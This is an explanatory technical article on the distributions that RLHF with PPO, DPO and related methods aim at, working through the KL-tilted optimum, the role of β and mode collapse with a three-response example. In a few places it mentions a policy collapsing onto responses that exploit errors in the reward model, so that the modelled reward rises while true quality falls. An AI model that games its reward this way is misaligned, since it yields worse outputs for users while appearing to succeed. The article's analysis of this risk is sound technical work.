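# Target policy distributions in preference-based fine-tuning: where PPO, DPO and related methods converge, and what the KL coefficient does

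## What is the target distribution of a fine-tuning method?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already write fluent text and use a record of choices between responses to adjust it towards the responses people prefer. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually run with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each method has a formula for scoring models, and training is a search for a model with a good score. The method's target distribution is the model that a perfect search would find.

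Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the phrase "target distribution" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that deciding which distribution a language model should have is a separate problem from getting the model to have it.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) therefore treats a language model as a policy π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is the response.

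*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes PPO as treating each token as an action and each response as an episode. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that an action can only append a token to the text so far, so the token probabilities determine exactly one distribution over whole responses. A policy can therefore be treated as a distribution over whole responses, which is easier when discussing targets.

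Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before any preference training. These probabilities are the model's complete policy for that prompt.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label that marks the better one. One reason to collect comparisons rather than scores is that Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. Ranking several responses at once can also yield many pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*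 that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods, a frontier model now picks the better response.

To turn labels into something a model can learn from, most methods assume that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x,y), and that rewards determine how often each response wins. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

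σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The difference in reward is the log-odds that one response beats the other.

Now give the three responses rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and C beats B with the same probability because the reward gap is the same. C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. Before fine-tuning, the model is least likely to produce C, the best response, so fine-tuning can improve the model.

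Only differences in reward matter in the formula, so rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would produce the same labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, states the general rule that two reward functions that differ by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

A rough check suggests that reward gaps of 1 and 2 are realistic. If two labellers judge independently and each chooses a given response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 61% for a gap of 1 and 79% for a gap of 2. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which falls between the two. The check is rough because gaps vary across real pairs, and it also assumes that all labellers share one reward function. Swamy and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry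 assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters, though they still use it for most of their analysis.

### The reference policy and KL divergence

Fine-tuning usually starts from a model trained on demonstrations of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference policy, π_ref, and penalise the model being trained for moving away from it. In the example, π_ref is the column 0.6, 0.3, 0.1.

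The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over responses drawn from p, of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two directions can differ drastically. If a policy π always answers C, KL(π‖π_ref) is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because the reference policy sometimes produces A and B while π never does. If π instead picks each response a third of the time, the two directions are much closer, at 0.24 and 0.20 nats.

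Researchers call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse direction and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward direction. The reverse divergence is averaged over the responses of the policy being trained, so it is large when that policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference policy. It stays finite if the policy stops giving some responses, and is only 0.51 nats for a policy that always answers A. The forward divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy can produce.

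Swamy and colleagues show that, in preference training, fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood minimises a forward divergence from the data to the model, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse divergence. The penalty itself, in standard RLHF, is also a reverse divergence.

### Two stages, or one

Standard RLHF has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. In the first, developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the recorded labels under the Bradley-Terry formula.

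In the second stage PPO trains the policy against the reward model. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that did better than expected, in steps of limited size. Averaged over prompts, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π. The KL coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. In the implementation that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes, the reward arrives only at the last token, while every token incurs its own KL charge, with β = 0.05 in the main experiments. Summed along a response, those charges equal β times the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the average of that log-ratio under π is the KL divergence.

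Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons to penalise a policy for moving away from the original model, even though that model is worse. The penalty preserves some randomness and keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Korbak and colleagues make the more basic point that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

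In the example, leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 with no KL penalty, so J = 0.5. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 with a penalty of 2.30β. J is then −0.30 at β = 1, worse than leaving the model unchanged, but 1.77 at β = 0.1, which is far better. At both settings, the best policy is a compromise between these two, the "tilted" distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

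DPO replaces both stages with one. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a classification loss that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both measured against the reference policy. It uses no separate reward model and does not sample from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues designed the loss so that, under suitable assumptions, it has the same optimum as the two-stage procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents RLHF and DPO as two views of a single problem.

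### The objective, the target and the trained policy

Claims such as "DPO and PPO do the same thing" are hard to assess because they may refer to any of three things.

The objective is the formula together with its inputs, which are the reward or the preference data, β and the reference policy. The target is the policy that optimises the objective exactly, and it can be derived mathematically without training a model. The trained policy is the policy that the model's weights encode when the run stops.

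Two methods can share a target even if their objectives differ, and methods that share a target can still produce different models. Rafailov and colleagues report an example of the latter, by their account of what DPO optimises. They trained models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the known true reward, and compared the reward each method achieved at a given KL from the reference policy. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO throughout, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They took the two methods to be optimising the same objective and concluded that DPO did so more efficiently. This result compares trained policies and does not show that DPO has a better target.

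The gap between the target and the trained policy can be measured when the reward is known. Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward and estimated the best attainable reward at each KL by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO still fell significantly short of that optimum, but longer training largely closed the gap. They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. Since a given reward, β and reference policy have only one target, this variation must come from the training process.

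A model may therefore disappoint for either of two reasons. According to Korbak and colleagues, the target may be misspecified, or it may be well specified but poorly approximated. More optimisation helps with the second problem but may well make the first worse, since it moves the policy closer to the wrong target. A flawed reward model is the obvious cause of misspecification, because the second stage of RLHF aims at the optimum for the learned reward, and people's actual preferences influence that stage only through this reward.

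### Four idealisations

Most theorems about targets describe a cleaner world than the one in which developers train models. Four simplifications do most of the work.

With infinitely many labels, C beats A in exactly 88.1% of their comparisons. With ten labels, there is a 28% chance that C wins every time, and the data then contain no sign that anyone ever prefers A. For this reason, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) distinguishes the empirical loss, which uses the labels collected, from the population loss, which uses the true preference probabilities. An exact minimiser of the population loss is called a population optimum, and it is usually what people mean by the point where a method "converges".

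**Full coverage.** Coverage is the extent to which the preference data contain the responses that the trained policy may produce. Labels on A and B alone give no information about the reward of C, which the target also depends on. Even when the data include all three responses, some pairs are much rarer than others. If developers draw two responses independently from the reference policy, they get A and B in 36% of draws, B and C in 6%, and the same response twice in 46%. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is pessimistic about fixed datasets covering enough for the strongest models. The DPO guarantees in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) need a global coverage assumption under a reverse KL penalty and a stronger condition under a forward one.

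Theorists call a model class "tabular" if it can represent any distribution, as if the model were a table with a free entry for every prompt and response. This is trivial with three responses. But the larger GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned had 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 different continuations of 24 tokens. No setting of the parameters can give each of those an independent probability. A weaker assumption is often enough: that the target is realisable, meaning that the model can represent that one distribution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, say that even this often fails in practice, for both policies and reward models. One of their examples is InstructGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters guided a policy with 175 billion.

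**Exact optimisation.** The theorems assume that training finds the true optimum of its objective, but real runs stop when the developer runs out of budget or decides to stop. Shi and colleagues use "exact optimization" more broadly, to mean unlimited data as well as a perfect optimiser. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, keep separate error terms for a limited model, a finite sample and an imperfect optimiser, which makes it easier to see why a guarantee fails. Their sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels, and adding labels doesn't reduce the other two errors.

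Not every claim needs all four assumptions. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF and direct training on preferences have the same optima, regardless of coverage or the number of labels, provided that optimisation is exact and that reward models and policies can express the same functions. If the objective includes a reference policy, the proof also requires realisability. They wanted to explain why two-stage methods had nevertheless performed better in repeated comparisons. If the theorem is right, at least one of its remaining assumptions must fail in real training.

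## What distribution does KL-penalised reward maximisation aim at?

For each prompt, the objective J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) has exactly one best policy, the tilted distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

A policy that can represent any distribution can treat each prompt separately, so the derivation below takes a single prompt and drops x.

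### Deriving the tilted distribution

Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The probabilities must sum to one. The standard way to impose such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal a constant c. Solving for the policy gives π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − c)/β). The probabilities sum to one only if c = β·log Z, which gives π*. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses this method for a distribution over problem-solving strategies instead of single responses and arrives at the same form.

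The constant c is a response's net reward at the optimum, meaning its reward minus its KL penalty. It is the same for every response. If C had a higher net reward than A, moving a little probability from A to C would increase J, so the policy would not be optimal.

In the running example at β = 1, the products π_ref·exp(r) for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739. Their sum is Z = 2.154, and π* = (0.279, 0.378, 0.343), rounded to sum to one. The net reward is 0.768 for all three responses. C's probability has more than tripled, but B is now the most likely response because the reference policy gave it three times the probability of C.

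Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since the sum has a term for every possible response. But Z cancels when two responses are compared:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]·exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

The reference odds of C against A are 1 to 6. A reward gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.39, so the target odds are 1.23 to 1.

### How far every other policy falls short

Setting derivatives to zero finds a candidate, but doesn't prove that it is the maximum. A second derivation does, and it also gives the score of every other policy. Bring the reward inside the logarithm and substitute Z·π*(y) for π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β):

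J(π) = β·Σ π(y)·log(π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/π(y))
= β·Σ π(y)·log(Z·π*(y)/π(y))
= β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof in full. The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so only π* attains the maximum J of β·log Z, and every other policy falls short by β·KL(π‖π*).

| Policy | Average reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | J at β = 1 | KL(π‖π*) |
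| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 0.971 |
| Always C | 2 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.070 |
| One third each | 1 | 0.241 | 0.759 | 0.008 |
| π* | 1.064 | 0.297 | 0.768 | 0 |

The last two columns sum to 0.768 in every row, apart from rounding. The fourth row shows that a policy can have a nearly optimal J and still behave visibly differently from the target. The policy in that row picks each response a third of the time, and its J is within 0.01 of the best score, but its probability for A is more than five percentage points above the target. This is possible because J is nearly flat close to the optimum.

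The objective now involves two divergences. KL(π‖π_ref) measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, and KL(π‖π*) measures how far it is from its target. Korbak and colleagues describe J as proportional to −KL(π‖π*), which leaves out the constant β·log Z. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but the rows above don't add up without it.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the two conditions for the identity. Z must be finite, which holds whenever response length is capped and rewards are finite. The policy must also give zero probability to any response that π_ref can never produce, because giving even one such response positive probability makes the penalty infinite.

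The identity also holds for models that can represent only some distributions. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves that π* maximises J among all distributions, and that the maximiser among the policies a given model can represent is whichever has the smallest KL(π‖π*).

### Shifting and rescaling the rewards

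Adding a constant k to every reward for a prompt multiplies both π_ref·exp(r/β) and Z by exp(k/β), so π* stays the same. Raising the rewards by 5, to 5, 6 and 7, adds 5 to the score of every policy in the table and doesn't change their ranking. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

This is fortunate, because preference labels leave that constant undetermined.

The shift has to be the same for every response to the prompt. A bonus of 0.1 per token does not meet this condition, because longer responses collect more of it. The level of the learned scores also matters when they are mixed with fixed ones. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place. If the reward model's scores had all been 5 points higher, that −1 would have been a much harsher penalty. They normalised the reward model to have mean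 0 on samples from the original model, which kept its scores comparable with the fixed −1.

Rescaling the rewards does change the target. Doubling them to 0, 2 and 4 at β = 1 changes it to (0.072, 0.268, 0.660). Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues also normalised the variance to 1. If the running example were the whole dataset, that step would widen its reward gaps from 1 to 1.49 and raise C's share of the target from 34% to 51%, even though no one's preferences had changed.

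### Which distributions can be targets?

The formula can also be solved for a reward that makes a chosen distribution p the target, provided p gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref. One such reward is r(y) = β·log(p(y)/π_ref(y)). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes this kind of reward as a correction, positive for outputs that the reference policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

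The backwards formula shows that a reward can express a preference about a whole distribution, such as a wish that half of all generated texts mention women. If the reference model mentions women in 20% of texts, a bonus of β·log 4 for each text that does so will bring the target to 50%. This contradicts Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, who argue that reward maximisation cannot express such preferences because a reward scores one text at a time.

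But the bonus depends on the 20%, which a rater reading one text can't know, and a different reference model would need a different bonus. So their claim holds for rewards that record how good a response is, which is what preference data are meant to supply, but not for rewards in general.

### The target without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the target in the example is a policy that always answers C. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, so the target may not be unique. The reference policy has no influence on the target.

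Korbak and colleagues point out that even a learner that sampled uniformly from every possible text would end up with all its probability on the best one, so better exploration doesn't prevent this collapse. They cite signs of it, including repetitive and less fluent text, in work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They also consider the objection that a translator or summariser needs only one good output, and reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor.

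A small error in the reward can also completely change the unpenalised target. Suppose B's true reward is 1.99, just below C's 2, but the reward model scores it at 2.01. Without a penalty, the target jumps from always C to always B. With the penalty at β = 1, B's share moves only from 62.1% to 62.6%. The error is harmless here because B and C are almost equally good, but it matters when the overrated response is bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this as a reason for the penalty, because without it the policy can collapse onto a few responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

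The penalty makes collapse a matter of degree, though. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives a lower bound on the target probability of the best option, given its reference probability and its reward lead over the runner-up. For an option that starts at 10%, like C, a lead of 6.8β guarantees a target probability of at least 99%.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates language-model fine-tuning. In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. The usual references are Todorov (2007) and Kappen and colleagues (2012). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits the tilted optimum to reinforcement learning papers from between 2010 and 2018.

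In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to a pretrained sequence model. They trained a recurrent neural network on melodies, kept a fixed copy as the prior, and rewarded a second network for following rules of music theory. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL(π‖π_ref), which equals J/β when c = β. Listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network. The method also produced a higher percentage of valid molecules when applied to strings that describe molecules.

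Jaques and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of adding the prior's log-probability to the reward. This keeps only one of the penalty's two terms, since −KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log π_ref(y) under π plus the entropy of π, a measure of how spread out the policy is. Without the entropy term, the optimal policy is deterministic again, so they had to restore randomness afterwards by sampling in proportion to the exponentials of the learned values.

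Citing this work, Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty to language models trained with a reward learned from human choices. They gave the formula for the optimal policy without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues note this and provide their own proof.

Reversing the direction of the penalty changes the target as well. *EMA Policy Gradient* works out the optimum under a forward penalty, β·KL(π_ref‖π). It has the form β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The example at β = 1 has a different target under each of the four objectives:

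| Objective | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward plus β·log π_ref | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.279 | 0.378 | 0.343 |
| Reward minus β·KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.480 |

### The Bayesian reading

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis. π* has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues treat π_ref as the prior over responses and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, which makes π* the posterior.

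Their appendix defines the evidence as an event, "optimality", that occurs with probability exp(r(y)) when the response is y, with β set to 1. A probability can't exceed one, so rewards must be zero or negative. This restriction is minor because subtracting a constant from the rewards doesn't change the target.

Lowering the example's rewards to −2, −1 and 0 gives likelihoods of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. We can then sample from π* exactly, without any training, by drawing a response from the reference policy, accepting it with probability equal to its likelihood, and drawing again if it is rejected. About 29% of draws are accepted.

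KL-penalised training targets the same distribution by another method, variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Dividing the gap identity by β gives J/β = log Z − KL(π‖π*), so raising J/β brings the policy closer to the posterior. J/β can never exceed log Z, and statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound.

In the Bayesian interpretation, the penalty belongs in the objective because the reference policy is the prior, which an update should take into account. In the reinforcement learning view, the penalty looks like a patch that stops the model from degenerating. The Bayesian interpretation also covers strict rules. If a model must never swear, the likelihood is 0 for responses with a swear word and 1 for the rest, so the posterior keeps the relative probabilities of all the clean responses.

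Sampling and training are alternative ways to reach the same target, so someone who cannot train a model may still be able to sample from its π*. Hwang and colleagues apply this idea to agents built on models they could access only through an interface. Their method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a separately trained model to estimate how promising each one is, and repeatedly drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. In theory, the distribution of the weighted attempts approaches π* as their number grows. The method beat prompting baselines in three test environments and, with enough computation, beat a smaller model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. These results are only indirect evidence about sampling from π*, because the experiments used approximate value estimates and selected a single best attempt at the end.

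Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence from a target work well, so the divergence must explain the success. The argument shows that a sensible target matters, but it is weaker as a case against reinforcement learning, since the two descriptions of J are equivalent by the gap identity. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) restates the position more mildly, describing RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution.

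### Where the reading is only an analogy

When β = 1 and the reward is the log-probability of some event, π* is exactly the reference policy conditioned on that event. For example, if r(y) is the log of the probability that y is inoffensive, π* is the reference policy conditioned on inoffensiveness. Most rewards are not log-probabilities of events.

Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment reward, for instance, was a classifier's log-odds that a text is positive. The resulting target is well defined, but it is not the distribution of positive texts. If the classifier rates two texts as 99% and 99.9% likely to be positive, conditioning on positivity would favour the second by less than 1%. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, the weights are 99 and 999, which favours the second by a factor of about ten.

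In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) count both prompting and fine-tuning with a KL penalty as ways to extract a conditional distribution from a pretrained model, but they are unsure whether this is the best way to think about models trained with RLHF.

Bradley-Terry rewards allow a literal Bayesian reading. If a rater sees A, B and C together and picks each with probability proportional to exp(r), the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Drawing a response from the reference policy and conditioning on its matching the rater's pick gives π* at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same construction needs ten raters who choose independently and all pick the sampled response. Nobody has collected those extra choices. The developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian analysis the data determine it.

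Korbak and colleagues avoid this problem in their appendix by absorbing β into the reward, but then one has to choose the reward's scale instead. They concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues call β a "hyperparameter without a clear meaning".

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives a separate Bayesian account of the earlier stage of RLHF, describing reward-model fitting as finding the most probable reward parameters given the human labels. The unknown is the reward function and the labels are real evidence about it, whereas Korbak and colleagues take the reward as fixed and treat the response as the unknown. Chaining the two stages doesn't make RLHF fully Bayesian, because the first passes on a single best estimate and discards the uncertainty around it. A reward of 2 therefore gets the same weight in π* whether it is backed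 by thousands of labels or is little more than a guess.

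## How do the KL coefficient and the reference model shape the optimum?

β enters the tilted distribution only through the factor exp(r/β), so it controls how strongly a difference in reward changes a response's probability. Statistical physics uses the same factor, with β as the temperature and reward as negative energy. A hot system moves among many states, but as it cools it comes to be almost always in its lowest-energy state. Here, however, the factor multiplies the reference policy instead of a uniform distribution.

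As β grows, r/β shrinks towards zero for every response, so all the factors approach 1 and π* approaches π_ref. As β falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. This is because, if every factor is divided by the largest one, the best response has a factor of 1 and a response whose reward is lower by d has a factor of exp(−d/β), which goes to zero. If several responses tie for best, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities, so even a tiny penalty makes the target unique.

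| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL(π*‖π_ref) | Variance of reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.378 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.0001 |

The row for β = 0.5 matches the earlier target for doubled rewards at β = 1.

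### Lowering β raises the expected reward

Write t for 1/β, so that log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + t·r(y) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to t is Σ π_ref(y)·r(y)·exp(t·r(y))/Z, which is the expected reward under π*. Differentiating the whole expression therefore gives

dπ*(y)/dt = π*(y)·(r(y) − E[r]).

As β falls, responses with above-average reward gain probability and those with below-average reward lose it. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over responses gives the rate at which the expected reward changes:

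dE[r]/dt = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r).

The reward has positive variance under π* unless every response the reference policy can produce has the same reward. Apart from that case, lowering β always raises the expected reward at the optimum. The reward in the objective is the modelled reward, so if the reward model is wrong, true quality may fall while the modelled reward rises.

In the example, the reward variance peaks at 0.62 near β = 1.12, where A and C are equally likely and the average reward is 1. B's share also peaks there, at 38%, because B's reward is above average at higher β and below average at lower β. At β = 0.1 almost no variance is left, so lowering β further barely raises the average reward.

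### The reward-KL frontier

For each β, the target policy π* has the highest expected reward of any policy whose KL from π_ref is no larger than its own. If another policy π has the same KL from π_ref, both have the same penalty, so their scores differ only because of reward. The previous section showed that π* scores higher by β·KL(π‖π*), which is positive, so π must have a lower expected reward. A policy with a smaller KL can't have a higher expected reward than π* either, because its penalty would also be lower, and π* would not be optimal.

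Lowering β from very large to very small values therefore traces the reward-KL frontier. For instance, the target for β = 0.46 has a reward of 1.66 at a KL of 1.20, while always answering B has a reward of 1 at the same KL. The frontier ends at the policy that always answers C, which has a reward of 2 at a KL of 2.30.

The slope of the frontier is β. Since KL(π*‖π_ref) = t·E[r] − log Z, its derivative with respect to t is E[r] + t·Var(r) − E[r] = t·Var(r). The derivative of E[r] is Var(r), so the ratio of reward gained to KL added is 1/t, which is β. At the target for β = 0.5, a small increase in KL raises expected reward by about half that amount.

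Because β falls along the frontier, each additional nat of KL divergence adds less reward. Moving from the reference policy to the β = 2 target increases the KL divergence by 0.07 nats and the reward by 0.26. Moving from β = 0.5 to β = 0.1 increases the KL divergence by 1.24 nats and the reward by 0.41.

This result explains why Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best attainable reward by reweighting samples, and why Rafailov and colleagues compared methods by reward at a given KL. Two runs at different points on the frontier can both be optimal for their own β, so comparing their rewards alone would not show which method optimised better.

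### When one response overtakes another

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the target through the odds formula from the previous section, written in logarithms:

log(π*(y)/π*(y′)) = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β.

For C against A this is log(0.1/0.6) + 2/β, or −1.79 + 2/β, which is positive only when β is below 1.12. By the same calculation, B overtakes A when β falls below 1.44, and C overtakes B when β falls below 0.91. The most likely response is therefore A at high β, B between those two values, and C at low β. At β = 1, C is more likely than A but less likely than B.

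The reference policy matters as much as β here. If better supervised fine-tuning had given C one third of A's probability instead of one sixth, C would have overtaken A at β = 1.82.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. According to the formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy gave more probability to the first output at β = 0.15 and to the second at β = 0.10.

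When two responses have equal rewards, the second term of the formula vanishes and the pair keeps its reference odds at every β. Suppose C has two equally good wordings, with reference probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. Both become more likely under the target as β falls, but the first stays nine times as likely as the second.

A response with zero reference probability has zero probability in the target, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities can have nearly the same effect. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward lead of 2 over another is still less likely in the target if its reference probability is more than e^20 (about 485 million) times smaller. Zero-probability responses are excluded because the KL penalty is reverse. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under a forward KL penalty, the optimum can include a response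 that the reference policy never produces, if its reward is higher than that of everything the reference policy does produce.

### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) accurately describes KL-regularised reinforcement learning as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by reward, but this tilt can leave a lot of diversity or almost none, depending on β. In the running example, the reference policy has an entropy of 0.90 nats, and the maximum for three responses is 1.10. At β = 1 the target's entropy is 1.09, so fine-tuning makes the model more diverse, because the reference policy gave A a large share of the probability. The target's entropy falls to 0.82 at β = 0.5 and to 0.001 at β = 0.1.

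GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings lie at the collapsed end of this range. They call a target multimodal if it gives all high-reward responses high probability. They find that even a perfect optimiser often wouldn't reach a multimodal policy, for either of two reasons.

A low β turns a small difference in reward into an enormous difference in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Few reward models are accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify that ratio.

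When answers earn exactly the same reward, the target policy keeps the odds between them from the reference policy. In mathematics training, for example, a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so if the reference policy strongly favours one correct solution over the others, the target does too. Changing β won't correct this imbalance, because β doesn't affect the odds between answers with equal rewards.

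In their simplest language-model experiment, they prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned the full reward. Across a range of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured.

This is weaker evidence for their theory than it looks. The target for this task keeps the base model's odds of answering 1 rather than 2. It predicts a policy that always answers 1 only if the base model nearly always did, and it never predicts one that always answers 2. If most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the rest settled on 2 and must have moved away from the target. Training, rather than the objective, therefore caused some of the collapse.

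### A reward that levels the good responses

The odds formula also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a reward threshold and, among the responses above it, pick the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor z. Every response above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) leaves the rewards of responses below the threshold unchanged. In the tilted distribution, its new term cancels π_ref(y), so every response that meets the threshold has the same probability as the anchor.

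With a threshold of 1 and β = 0.1 in the running example, B is the anchor and C's reward changes from 2 to 1.11. The target becomes half B and half C, with an average reward of 1.5 instead of 2. MARA thus treats everything above the threshold as equally good. This loses no quality when all correct answers earn 1, but with graded rewards the threshold determines how much quality the developer gives up for diversity.

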